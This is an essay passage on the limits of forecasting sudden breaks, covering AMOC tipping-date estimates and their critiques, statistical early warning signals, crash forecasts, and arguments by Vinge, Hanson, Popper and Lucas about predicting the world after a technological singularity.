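Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute for direct measurements of the circulation. They subtracted twice the global average warming to remove the part of the trend that the circulation did not cause. In 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation had risen above their normal range by about 1970.

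To get a date, they assumed that the circulation follows a version of the equation above and that conditions have moved towards the tipping point in a straight line since 1924. Extending the line gave 2057. A second method, which finds the values that make the whole record most probable, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109. The originally published interval was earlier, and the University of Copenhagen (2023) announced a collapse between 2025 and 2095 "with 95 percent certainty". The researchers then found a coding error that moved the estimate by eight years (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2024, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*).

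They acknowledged that a collapse might be only partial, and that the true uncertainty is larger because the interval assumes that the model is approximately correct. Their formulas also leave little time for a warning. With their fitted values, the rise in variance can be detected with a 50-year window only from about 59 years before the tipping point. From about 20 years before it, the average wait for a chance disturbance to cause the collapse is less than 50 years, and they no longer consider the signal useful.

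### Dates for systems that cannot tip

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the second method to simulated data from a system with no tipping point. They gave the data a downward trend and disturbances that became more correlated over time. The method produced a finite tipping date in every run because it assumes that a tipping point exists and estimates only its date.

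The result also depends on the choice of temperature data. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so compilers of global datasets have to fill large gaps. The dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills them with values close to normal, which makes early temperatures look too steady and later ones more variable by comparison. Of the datasets Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, it was the only one in which variance rose over the whole period. With other datasets and other substitutes for the circulation, the estimated dates ranged from about 2050 to infinity.

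*Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) then added a cubic term to the equation, which lets the model represent either a tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. The new model fitted the same temperatures at least as well, and its best fit contained no tipping point. When the original method was applied to data simulated from this fit, it again gave tipping dates around the middle of this century. So we cannot determine from the temperature record whether there is a tipping point at all. This is the same problem as choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve before growth slows.

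They also tested the 95 per cent interval. The original procedure's intervals almost never contained the true date in a simulation where that date was 3924. This failure largely disappears if the true date is close to 2065, so it does not show that 2065 is wrong. But when the true date was 2174, about 15 per cent of the runs gave intervals at least as early as the published one. Much of the apparent precision came from a penalty on small values of one parameter. Without the penalty, the interval was 2042 to 2834 with the original code and 2042 to 5108 with an improved version.

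Both critical papers accept that the circulation may have become less stable. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider detecting a loss of stability much more reliable than dating a collapse, provided that researchers compare several datasets and avoid relying on variance. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) found that none of 27 climate models reproduces the slowing down seen in the temperature index. Since no other process in the models produces it either, Boers concludes that the observed signal probably comes from the circulation. This is reasonable evidence, but it rules out only the alternative causes that the models include.

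Other specialists are more sceptical of statistical warning signals. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts, who broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken and that these signals are "not yet fit for purpose". They disagreed about whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point, but forecasts of weakening do not depend on the answer. According to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, a study that used observations to correct climate models projects a slowdown of 43 to 59 per cent by 2100, although other experts consider the size and timing uncertain.

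Some researchers look for warning signs in the physical mechanism behind a break. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes monitoring how much fresh water the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) carries across the ocean's southern boundary. In the paper's simulated collapse, the usual statistical warning signs depended on which years were analysed. In a later simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north 25 years before a collapse began. Van Westen cautioned in Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse* that the real delay would probably differ because the simulation left out global warming. A physical sign is therefore better at showing that something is wrong than at predicting when the break will come.

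### Breaks that come without slowing down

Critical slowing down can warn only of breaks in which a resting state gradually loses its stability. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) distinguishes these from two other kinds. In noise-induced tipping, a disturbance pushes the system out of a resting state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, and it tips even though a slower change of the same size would not have tipped it.

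An outside shock is an extreme case of the first kind. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs left no trace in the fluctuations of animal populations beforehand, because its path did not depend on them. Astronomers could have predicted the impact only by observing the asteroid. Fluctuations can still indicate how large a shock a system would survive. In the equation above, the distance from the resting point to the edge is 2√*c*, so when the recovery rate halves, a shock half as large is enough to push the system over the edge. This helps in judging vulnerability, but not in predicting when a shock will come.

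The usual warning signal is also weaker when conditions change quickly. Lohmann simulated many copies of a system whose conditions moved quickly through a tipping point. Variance and autocorrelation rose strongly only long after the threshold, just before the visible collapse, so such a warning may come too late to prevent it. The signal was weaker still when he estimated it from single records, as researchers must do for the real climate.

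Variance can rise without a break being near, because disturbances can get bigger while recovery stays as fast as before. Variance can also fall before a break. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the slopes around the resting state get steeper before a switch, so that variance and autocorrelation fall. If either a rise or a fall can count as a warning, researchers need to know the mechanism before they look at the data.

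### Crash forecasts from shrinking waves

Johansen and Sornette, who fitted shrinking waves to world population, used the same idea to forecast stock-market crashes. In their theory, traders in a bubble copy one another more and more, until at a critical time *T* a small event could make them all sell together. The price before then should follow roughly

price = *A* − *B*(*T* − *t*)^*β* × [1 + *C* cos(*ω* log(*T* − *t*) + *φ*)]

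With *β* between 0 and 1, the price stays finite but rises ever more steeply as *T* approaches. The cosine adds waves that are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time remaining, so researchers call the pattern log-periodic. If each wave is half as long as the last, for example, peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before *T*. A forecaster can use the first few peaks to work out *T*, the date on which they converge.

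*Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* fitted the formula to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from about 1980 to 1999, in segments of about a year and a half. A fit counted as an alarm when *β* was between 0.1 and 0.8 and *ω* was between 6 and 9. In that range of *ω*, each wave is roughly 35 to 50 per cent as long as the one before. There were nine alarms, of which two to four were false, depending on what counts as a crash.

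These were hindcasts, with ranges for *β* and *ω* that matched known crashes, so the record is less impressive than it would be for real forecasts. An alarm could also count as correct even if the estimate of *T* was wrong, which makes the score a poor measure of whether the method can date a crash. The forecasts made in advance included clear failures. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* lists two false alarms, in October 1997, when the market fell 7 per cent and quickly recovered, and in October 1999. Johansen and Sornette considered both consistent with their theory, in which *T* is only the most probable time for a crash and a bubble may end without one. This position is coherent, but it means that no single failure can count against the theory and only a long list of dated forecasts could test it.

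*Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* raises a more basic objection, that no convincing model explains why crashes should be critical points. It also describes one success of the method, in which the intervals between successive lows implied that the next would be 48, give or take 4, and it was 44. In another case, equally regular intervals pointed to a crash at the end of November, but none came. Because the formula has seven adjustable numbers and prices are noisy, an analyst will sometimes find shrinking waves by chance.

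### Tests that find a break afterwards

Economists usually ask whether a break has already happened. In Gregory Chow's 1960 test, the economist picks a date, fits the same equation separately to the data before and after it, and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. Later tests search over many possible dates and set a higher threshold, because a large difference is more likely to turn up by chance when many dates are tried.

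Such tests need several years of data from after the break. Suppose an economy's growth has long averaged 2 per cent a year, with typical yearly deviations of two percentage points, and the average then rises to 4 per cent. If yearly deviations are independent, an economist who already knows which year to test needs about eight years of new data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By then the economy is 17 per cent larger than it would have been on the old trend. An economist who has to search for the year of the break would need more years of data.

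The same delay affects the Atlantic. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that the instruments, which began recording in 2004, would need at least 29 to 67 years of data to detect a decline with 90 per cent confidence. That puts detection between 2033 and 2071 at the earliest. This may still leave time to act on a slow change, but if growth were doubling every few months, the world could look very different before a test on annual figures gave any result.

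### When earlier data are informative

Data from before a break can give useful warning when these conditions hold:

- The system returns to a resting state after small disturbances, and the expected break comes from that state losing stability.
- Conditions change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover.
- Disturbances are frequent enough to measure but too small to cause the break early.
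- The record is long, people measured it in the same way throughout, and it covers the part of the system that is losing stability.
- Researchers can check the signal on similar cases, including ones in which no break followed.

To use a warning to predict when a break will happen, a forecaster must also know how the system behaves far from the threshold and how conditions will change. Someone who knows all this may not need the warning statistics. *Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011) points out that with an accurate model, researchers can compute the threshold directly. Lohmann calls a similar difficulty a catch-22, because the signals appeal to people who lack a realistic model but are hard to interpret without one.

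World history fits the first condition poorly because hyperbolic growth has no resting state. In the earlier example that reaches infinity in year 100, an economy that starts 1 per cent larger is 11 per cent larger by year 90, so the disturbance grows instead of fading. Under exponential growth the disturbance stays at 1 per cent, and neither kind of growth has a recovery that could slow down.

The growth rate is more promising, since it tends to return to normal after a recession. But annual figures for world output go back only to about 1950. If they were split into two halves of about 38 years, a doubling of the variance would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance. In the table above, the variance doubles only when conditions are three-quarters of the way to the tipping point. A financial crisis or a pandemic could produce the same increase without any tipping point nearby.

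The signal can also hardly be checked against past breaks, because nobody has annual output figures from before the transitions to farming and industry. Lohmann describes human-caused climate tipping as a "zero-shot" prediction problem, because researchers cannot test their methods on earlier examples, and argues that predicting it therefore requires a very strong theoretical basis. Climate scientists at least have physical equations and many simulated collapses.

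Most proposed singularities also involve a new cause of growth, not the gradual weakening of an existing balance. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for instance, would not arise from instability in the present economy. Even if the engineers building it had seen it coming for years, output figures from before it contributed anything would show no trace of it, just as animal populations showed no trace of the asteroid before it hit.

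## The argument that the far side cannot be known

Many people who expect a singularity also claim that nobody can know anything about what follows it. If they are right, even a perfect warning of the break would not help anyone prepare. They have based this claim on the nature of more intelligent minds, the way knowledge grows, and the tendency of old regularities to fail in new conditions.

### Goldfish, dogs and superhuman minds

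In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now, when they extrapolated technology carefully, they reached superhuman minds within decades and did not know how to write about them.

Vinge did not think that faster thinking alone would produce the wall. He doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would arrive at any human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". His claim concerned "strong superhumanity", a mind as different from ours as ours is from a dog's. He also compared people trying to understand such a mind to goldfish trying to understand people. In steps, his argument is:

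1. After the break, minds far more intelligent than people will largely determine what happens.
2. No mind can foresee what a far more intelligent mind will do.
3. Therefore people cannot foresee what will happen after the break.

In the 1998 symposium that Hanson organised, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned premise 1. He observed that intelligence does not automatically bring control, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria can both be called the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly need different things. If superintelligent machines also needed things that people do not use, much of human life could go on about as predictably as before. Vinge found this plausible but warned that some lesser superhumans might stay in the places where people live. The comparison with bacteria is only partly reassuring, because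 people make antibiotics for their own purposes, and bacteria in hospitals now have to survive them. Premise 1 is therefore uncertain, but nobody in the symposium showed that it is false.

Hanson attacked premise 2, which assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that none can understand a mind much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything in the abstract. People can think abstractly, and they have built sciences of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very unlike their own. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Incomprehensible Minds* that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He added that groups of people already understand and manage systems that no individual could.

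Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made a similar point using the theory of computation. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can, so no thought should be permanently out of reach. But at one step a second, a person would need more than 30,000 years to follow what a machine does in one second at a trillion steps a second. That is too slow to help a forecaster, so Hanson's reply is more useful, because it requires only a grasp of a mind's general nature.

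*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also rejects a single scale of intelligence. On its account, even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and an excellent result on one kind of task does not show broad ability. This weakens the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't make AI easier to predict. Someone who knows only that a system is brilliant at mathematics has little basis for predicting how well it negotiates.

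Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had even come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He kept the strong claim of unknowability as an intuition and defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in this wording. Later in the discussion he complained that Vinge's concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

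### Predicting what one does not understand

Vinge's milder claim is about understanding, but a forecaster needs prediction, and people can have either one without the other. They understand the weather, for example, but can't predict it far ahead. In the symposium's open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney gave an example of prediction without understanding. He pointed out that insects understand nothing about people but still predict some of what people do. A butterfly that flies away from large animals treats a human being as a possible threat, and it is sometimes right. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for millennia using similarly crude models. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

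But insects acquired those models through natural selection, over countless encounters with large animals. The dodo had no such history with people and did not avoid the sailors who killed it. Moths circle electric lamps because their method of steering evolved before such lamps existed. To predict something without understanding it, people need either a record of similar encounters or some other reason to expect a particular result, and they have no record of encounters with superhuman minds.

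Chess provides a reason of the second kind. If a spectator could predict every move of a program that beats all human players, the spectator could beat those players too by making the predicted moves. So a weak player cannot predict all the moves of a much stronger one, and to that extent premise 2 is correct. A spectator with an even chance of guessing each of the program's moves would get all 40 moves of a typical game right about once in a trillion games.

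But the spectator can still predict who will win. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91. A club player rated 1,600 who faces a program rated 3,600 should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. As the gap in skill widens, the moves get harder to predict and the result gets easier. Premise 2 misses this because it treats "what a mind will do" as a single thing.

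The prediction depends on knowing what the program is trying to achieve. A parent playing a six-year-old may be trying to lose, and someone who didn't know this would bet on the wrong player. Skill must also affect the result. Competent players draw at noughts and crosses, however much cleverer one of them is. The method also cannot predict the winner between two equally strong superhuman programs, which matters if several such minds compete after a break.

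Chess is also unusually well defined. Its rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw, and ratings summarise many earlier games. In business or war, a capable opponent may find a move that nobody knew was possible, and the result may be one that nobody had listed. The chess example still refutes the claim that greater intelligence makes everything about a mind's behaviour unpredictable, but to apply it outside chess, a forecaster needs evidence about the mind's goals, its abilities in the relevant area and the range of possible results.

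### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper's argument does not require superhuman minds. He directed it at historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws or rhythms in history and use them to predict its course. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was "a poor method". By 1957 he believed that he had refuted it on strictly logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the steps, of which these are the core:

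1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

From this Popper inferred that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and hence that historicism fails.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 rests on the idea that people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. If a scientist could work out next year's discoveries in full, the scientist would already have made them. Popper also offered a more formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. This reasoning is right, but it covers only the content of a discovery. A mathematician can be nearly certain that somebody will eventually calculate more digits of π than anyone knows today,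 without being able to name those digits.

Forecasters can therefore predict a good deal about the growth of knowledge. The trend forecast for the price of solar panels worked even though no one knew which improvements would make them cheaper. Likewise, von Foerster and colleagues could forecast that technology would keep up with population without foreseeing any particular crop or fertiliser.

McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the step from Popper's premises to his conclusion. Malthus predicted that a growing population would soon outrun its resources and starve. He could not have known what people would later learn about food production, land management and birth control, but his forecast also assumed that they would learn nothing important. Someone who knew no more than he did, but expected yields to keep rising, would have done much better.

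People who know about a forecast can also change the outcome. McDonough points out that Karl Marx gave capitalists a chance to correct capitalism's weaknesses by publishing his account of them. Publication can make a prediction about its readers wrong if they have a reason to act on it, but it doesn't affect a prediction about something they cannot change.

Popper thought his argument left room for some social predictions, such as economists' forecasts of certain developments under specified conditions. McDonough's example is a particular tax cut, whose effect on growth an economist might forecast with some confidence for the next few years, but not for 50 or 100 years ahead. Popper was arguing against the much grander claim that one historical epoch must give way to another.

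That target includes some forecasts of a singularity. Anyone who says that a law of accelerating progress makes a transition inevitable is predicting the course of history from its rhythm, and Popper would have rejected that prediction along with Marx's. People who use his argument to show that nobody can see past the break should therefore be careful about their grounds for expecting the break. The argument also gives no reason to place the limit of foresight at the break, since people in 1750 could not know the contents of future discoveries either. A break might change how many such discoveries arrive in a year.

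### Lucas and the change of regime

The third argument starts from the models that economists use to predict the effects of a policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the usual model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *ε* is chance and *θ* is a set of numbers that describe how people and businesses behave. Economists estimate *θ* from past data and use it to calculate what would happen under a new policy. Lucas's objection, which economists call the Lucas critique, is that people choose their behaviour partly in response to the policy they expect. When the policy changes, *θ* changes too, and the old estimates no longer apply.

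His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that economies do better when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers know their own prices but not the general price level. When their prices rise more than they expected, they cannot tell whether people want more of their product or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more in case it is the former. Suppose the result is

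output = 100 + 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

and inflation has averaged 2 per cent, which is what everyone expects. In years when it reaches 4 per cent, output is 101. An economist looking at these data would see a stable trade-off, and the government might decide to keep inflation at 4 per cent for good. Once sellers expect 4 per cent, output goes back to 100. The old relationship described the past correctly and still gave the wrong answer about the new policy.

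The 0.5 can also change, because in the model it depends on how much of the unexpected variation in a seller's prices usually comes from demand for that seller's product. If half the variance comes from that demand and half from the general price level, the figure might be 0.5. If the general price level then becomes twice as erratic, its variance quadruples, only a fifth of the total variance comes from demand for the product, and the figure falls to 0.2.

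Applied to a singularity, the argument runs:

1. Forecasters estimated a regularity from data on the old regime.
2. The regularity depends on how people behaved, or what technology could do, under that regime.
3. The break will change that behaviour or technology.
4. Therefore the regularity need not hold after the break.

This is the strongest of the three arguments. The population hyperbola is a good example, since it failed once families chose to have fewer children. But the argument shows only that a regularity need not hold, and some do. American output per person, for instance, kept growing at roughly the same pace as electricity and computers arrived.

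Premise 2 also has to be true of the particular regularity. A country's population changes by births minus deaths plus net migration. This rule held before, during and after the fall in birth rates because it is arithmetic and does not depend on what parents want.

Lucas thought his critique had "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, because behaviour usually changes slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their estimates. If *θ* drifts at random, forecasts for the next few quarters can be accurate even though uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. But behaviour sometimes changes immediately. For example, when everyone knows a tax increase is temporary, people change the share of their income they spend, because they expect their income to recover.

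He also argued that forecasts across a change of policy can work if the government follows a rule that people understand, because economists can then estimate how *θ* depends on the rule and work out what a different rule would do. If the government changes policy without any announced pattern, even a good economist cannot predict how people will respond. The first arrival of superhuman minds would be closer to the unannounced change, since nobody could have learned from earlier cases how to respond. The record of growth regimes contains only two clear transitions, far too few to estimate how behaviour depends on the regime.

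Economists influenced by Lucas tried to escape the problem by basing their models on tastes, technology and natural resources, which policy should not affect. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models are open to the critique as well. They would be especially vulnerable in a technological singularity. Technology would change by definition, and the relevant tastes might also change if machines made many of the decisions. Only natural resources would be likely to stay roughly as they were, and machines might find new ways to reach them.

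### What complete unpredictability would mean

Nielsen thought that much of the dispute came from an overly strict idea of prediction. A prediction only has to give some outcomes higher probabilities than others, and it doesn't have to be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. On this view, calling the world after a break completely unpredictable means saying that people should consider every possible future equally likely.

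The claim that the far side cannot be known is difficult to state consistently. One way to express total ignorance is to give every possible future the same probability. If the possible futures are "people survive" and "people die out", survival has a 50 per cent chance. If survival is then divided into futures with more people than today and futures with no more than today, there are three possibilities and survival has a 67 per cent chance, although only the list has changed. Someone could instead refuse to give any probabilities, but then they have no basis for calling the break likely to be good, bad or important.

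Nielsen's standard is easy to meet, however. A forecaster who considers an outcome 51 per cent likely has made a prediction, but hardly a useful one. Nielsen was fairly confident that people could rule out some possibilities on physical grounds, but much less sure that they could say anything about future social, political or economic institutions. His definition refutes the claim that prediction is impossible, but it doesn't show that the available predictions are useful.

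Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about how present choices affect the world after the break, trying to steer the outcome is pointless. A government choosing between two ways of developing advanced AI, for example, would have no reason to prefer either for its long-term results, because it could not tell which made a good result more likely. People could still have a reason to delay the break, since they would get more years of a world they understand.

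This shows that anyone who gives advice about how to reach a good singularity has already rejected complete unpredictability, though it does not prove that prediction is possible, because people might have to act blindly. In his contribution to the symposium, for example, Yudkowsky called the question of what life would be like afterwards unanswerable, but answered yes when asked whether the singularity would be good. He based that answer on a forecast that superintelligent minds would discover what is truly good and act on it, a view he later abandoned.

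Vinge was more careful. In 1993 he wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is the right one. In 1998 he said that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". In *Singularity*, another post to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) ranked several scenarios by probability. The first was a very rapid transition through a network of many small processors, and the second was no singularity at all, because people fail to manage complex software. He called the exercise foolish, and it was mostly about how the transition would happen, but he would have had little reason to attempt it if he had thought the far side was entirely unknowable.

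### Details, outcomes and concepts

A spectator at a chess match can know the outcome without knowing the moves. A spectator who doesn't know the outcome is worse off, but still knows what the possible outcomes are. If the players abandon the board and start doing something else, the spectator may not even know whether "winning" still means anything.

Vinge's argument about intelligence and Popper's argument about knowledge both establish that people cannot predict certain details, such as each step of a much more capable mind's plans or the content of next century's discoveries. Extending either argument to outcomes would require showing that the outcome depends on those details. The result of a chess game between a strong program and a weaker player mostly does not, because the program has many ways to win. But the result of an arms race between two equal powers might, because a single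 unforeseen invention could decide the winner.

Vinge came closest to an argument about concepts when he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". In a further post, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) objected that "horizon" suggests the same people moving on to better things. He was not sure that the idea of a lasting self would survive. An embryo becomes a child, but it seems odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. In his 1993 essay he had imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and change size to fit the problem. He thought that even the frame of good and evil would no longer fit, because it assumes separate minds that communicate slowly.

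If a mind makes three copies of itself and two of them later merge, it is unclear how many people there are. In a world where this happens, a forecast of the number of people alive in 2100 may have no correct answer until somebody decides how to count. Ordinary uncertainty can be reduced with more data or a better model, but this problem cannot. It also makes any list of possible futures incomplete. A forecaster can leave some probability for "something else", but cannot use past experience to say how much.

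This problem affects some questions far more than others. It would still make sense to ask how many human beings with biological bodies are alive, or how much energy machines use, however strange minds become. Concepts such as "employee", "citizen" and "election" would be easier to disrupt because they depend on many more features of present society. So Vinge is probably right that some of today's questions would no longer make sense after a sufficiently deep change, but he gave no reason to think that all of them would stop making sense.

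Bostrom described another kind of ignorance, which is not knowing what it would be like to live in the future. People might know roughly what a future civilisation was trying to achieve and still be unable to imagine its experiences. He accepted that posthumans' experiences could be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to goldfish. But people could still usefully predict much of what posthumans would do.

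### A wall or a fog

Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon in the future, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". A sharp horizon would leave forecasters no reason to look beyond it, but if the future only gradually becomes harder to predict, they can still make out its broad features before its details and see further with more work.

The two pictures are more compatible than they seem, because how far ahead we can predict depends partly on how much changes, not only on how much time passes. Suppose a forecaster can make useful predictions about technology until the world has made 25 years of progress at today's pace. If that pace continues, the forecaster can predict 25 years ahead. The table shows what happens if progress becomes ten times as fast in year 5.

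| Years from now | Progress at a steady pace, in today's years | Progress with a tenfold speed-up in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 20 | 155 |

With the speed-up, the forecaster's predictions are useful for only seven years. If progress became a hundred times as fast, they would fail about ten weeks after the break. Each discovery would add no more uncertainty than before, but discoveries would come so quickly that prediction would seem to become impossible almost immediately after the break.

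Hanson had said that the real disagreement was about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that that much change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Hanson doubted this because economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years without any increase in the speed of human brains. It had also barely accelerated in the twentieth century, while computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to make a difference. Hanson's observation about computers has less force now than in 1998, because AI does a measurable share of AI research, though nobody has seen anything like a hundredfold speed-up.

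The table is too pessimistic because it treats every forecast as depending on progress in the same way. Next year's best computer design may be obsolete within weeks of a break, but a new discovery does not change the distance to the Moon. A forecast still holds after thousands of discoveries if the facts it depends on have not changed.

The thesis therefore survives only as a claim about particular forecasts, and none of the three arguments supports Vinge's original claim that the far side is unknowable. People cannot foresee the detailed plans of much more capable minds or what those minds will discover, and some present concepts may stop applying. After the break, a past regularity is no longer good evidence by itself, so anyone who relies on one needs a separate reason to think its cause still operates. If change is fast enough, most forecasts of technology and institutions will fail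 soon after the break.

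## What can be forecast about the far side, and how to state it

To say anything about the world after a break, a forecaster has to look for causes that the break is unlikely to remove. The usual candidates are physical and mathematical limits, competition among things that can copy themselves, and the goals of whoever ends up with the most power.

### Limits on what anyone can do

Nothing travels faster than light, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away. Anyone who sends a question there will therefore wait more than eight years for an answer, however intelligent they have become. This forecast assumes only that relativity is right about the speed limit and that the star stays roughly where it is.

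The speed of light also limits growth in the very long run. Suppose a civilisation spreads from Earth in every direction at nearly that speed. After *t* years, the radius of its territory is proportional to *t* and the volume to *t*³, so the volume grows at a rate of 3/*t* a year. That is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. The civilisation's supply of matter and energy therefore can't keep growing exponentially.

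On Earth, energy could become a limit much sooner. People use about 20 trillion watts, and roughly 9,000 times as much sunlight reaches the planet. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would need all of that sunlight after 35 years, and one that doubled every month would need it after 13 months. The assumption that energy use rises in step with output is weak, because people keep finding ways to get more value from each unit of energy.

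Even a secure limit only excludes futures, and it leaves open who governs or how people earn a living.

Proved mathematical limits do not depend on observation, as physical limits do, but many of the limits that computer scientists rely on are only conjectures. In October 2026, two of the best-known turned out to be false. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, which the textbook method solves in about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network, which the textbook method solves in about *n*³ steps for *n* points. According to the conjectures, no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and for decades researchers had found only tiny savings.

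*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Both problems reduce to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only a few entries of the result matter. The new method skips most of the work for the other entries. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave a shorter argument within the month.

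The evidence for the hypotheses had seemed good. Researchers had linked them to many other problems by showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, so every failure to find a fast method looked like further evidence that all the problems were hard. But as Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, such a link also becomes an algorithm once one of the problems turns out to be easy, so a single discovery sped up many of them at once. Because linked conjectures can fail together, a forecaster who relies on a hundred of them is closer to relying on one conjecture than on a hundred independent ones.

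There were also proofs, which still hold. One shows that 3SUM takes about *n*² steps for any method that learns about the numbers only by testing combinations of three at a time. The new algorithm doesn't rely only on such tests, so the limit doesn't apply to it. A forecast can safely rest on a proof that covers every possible method, but a proof that covers only some methods is a safe basis only until somebody finds another kind. A long record of failure is just a trend that may break. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no method for solving general logic puzzles is much faster than trying every answer, was not refuted in October, but it too is a conjecture.

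The refutation changed little in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent reduces the work for a billion numbers by less than 2 per cent, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the work to halve. A forecast that 3SUM on a billion numbers would need "around 10¹⁸ steps" is therefore still right for now, although a forecast that the exponent would never fall was wrong. When a limit is only a conjecture, a forecast that leaves some margin for error is much more likely to last.

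### Competition and *The Age of Em*

Arguments from competition have a simple form:

1. Some minds, businesses or cities spread faster than others.
2. Their copies inherit whatever made them spread.
3. Nobody protects the slower ones from being crowded out.
4. Therefore the fast spreaders will eventually make up most of the population.

If one mind in a thousand agrees to be copied and its copies double in number every month, while the rest refuse, its copies make up just over half of all minds after ten months. A forecaster who knows this can predict that most minds will be willing to be copied, without knowing anything else about them.

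*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed forecast of this kind. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model made by scanning a person's brain, and it behaves much as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and copy, and that brains remain too poorly understood to redesign beyond small tweaks. He then applies standard economics, physics and social science to work out what such a world would be like.

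Hanson's argument centres on wages. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the cost of running an em, plus the cost of training one divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If hardware costs $1 an hour and training costs $10 million, spread over a million copies, the training adds $10 per copy. That is negligible over a career, so the wage is only a little above $1 an hour. An employer who offered $32 would find other ems willing to copy themselves and do the work for less. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about four times the hardware cost once scans of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful tweaks exist.

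The em population can be estimated from the wage, because copying remains worthwhile until an extra em earns only slightly more than it costs. In standard models, wages halve when the number of workers rises eightfold and the supply of buildings and machines stays the same. A fall from $32 to $1 is five halvings, which requires about 33,000 times as many workers. Roughly 3.5 billion people work today, so that would mean more than 100 trillion workers. With more machines, the number would be even larger. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's ems as clans of billions or possibly trillions of copies, descended from about 1,000 people.

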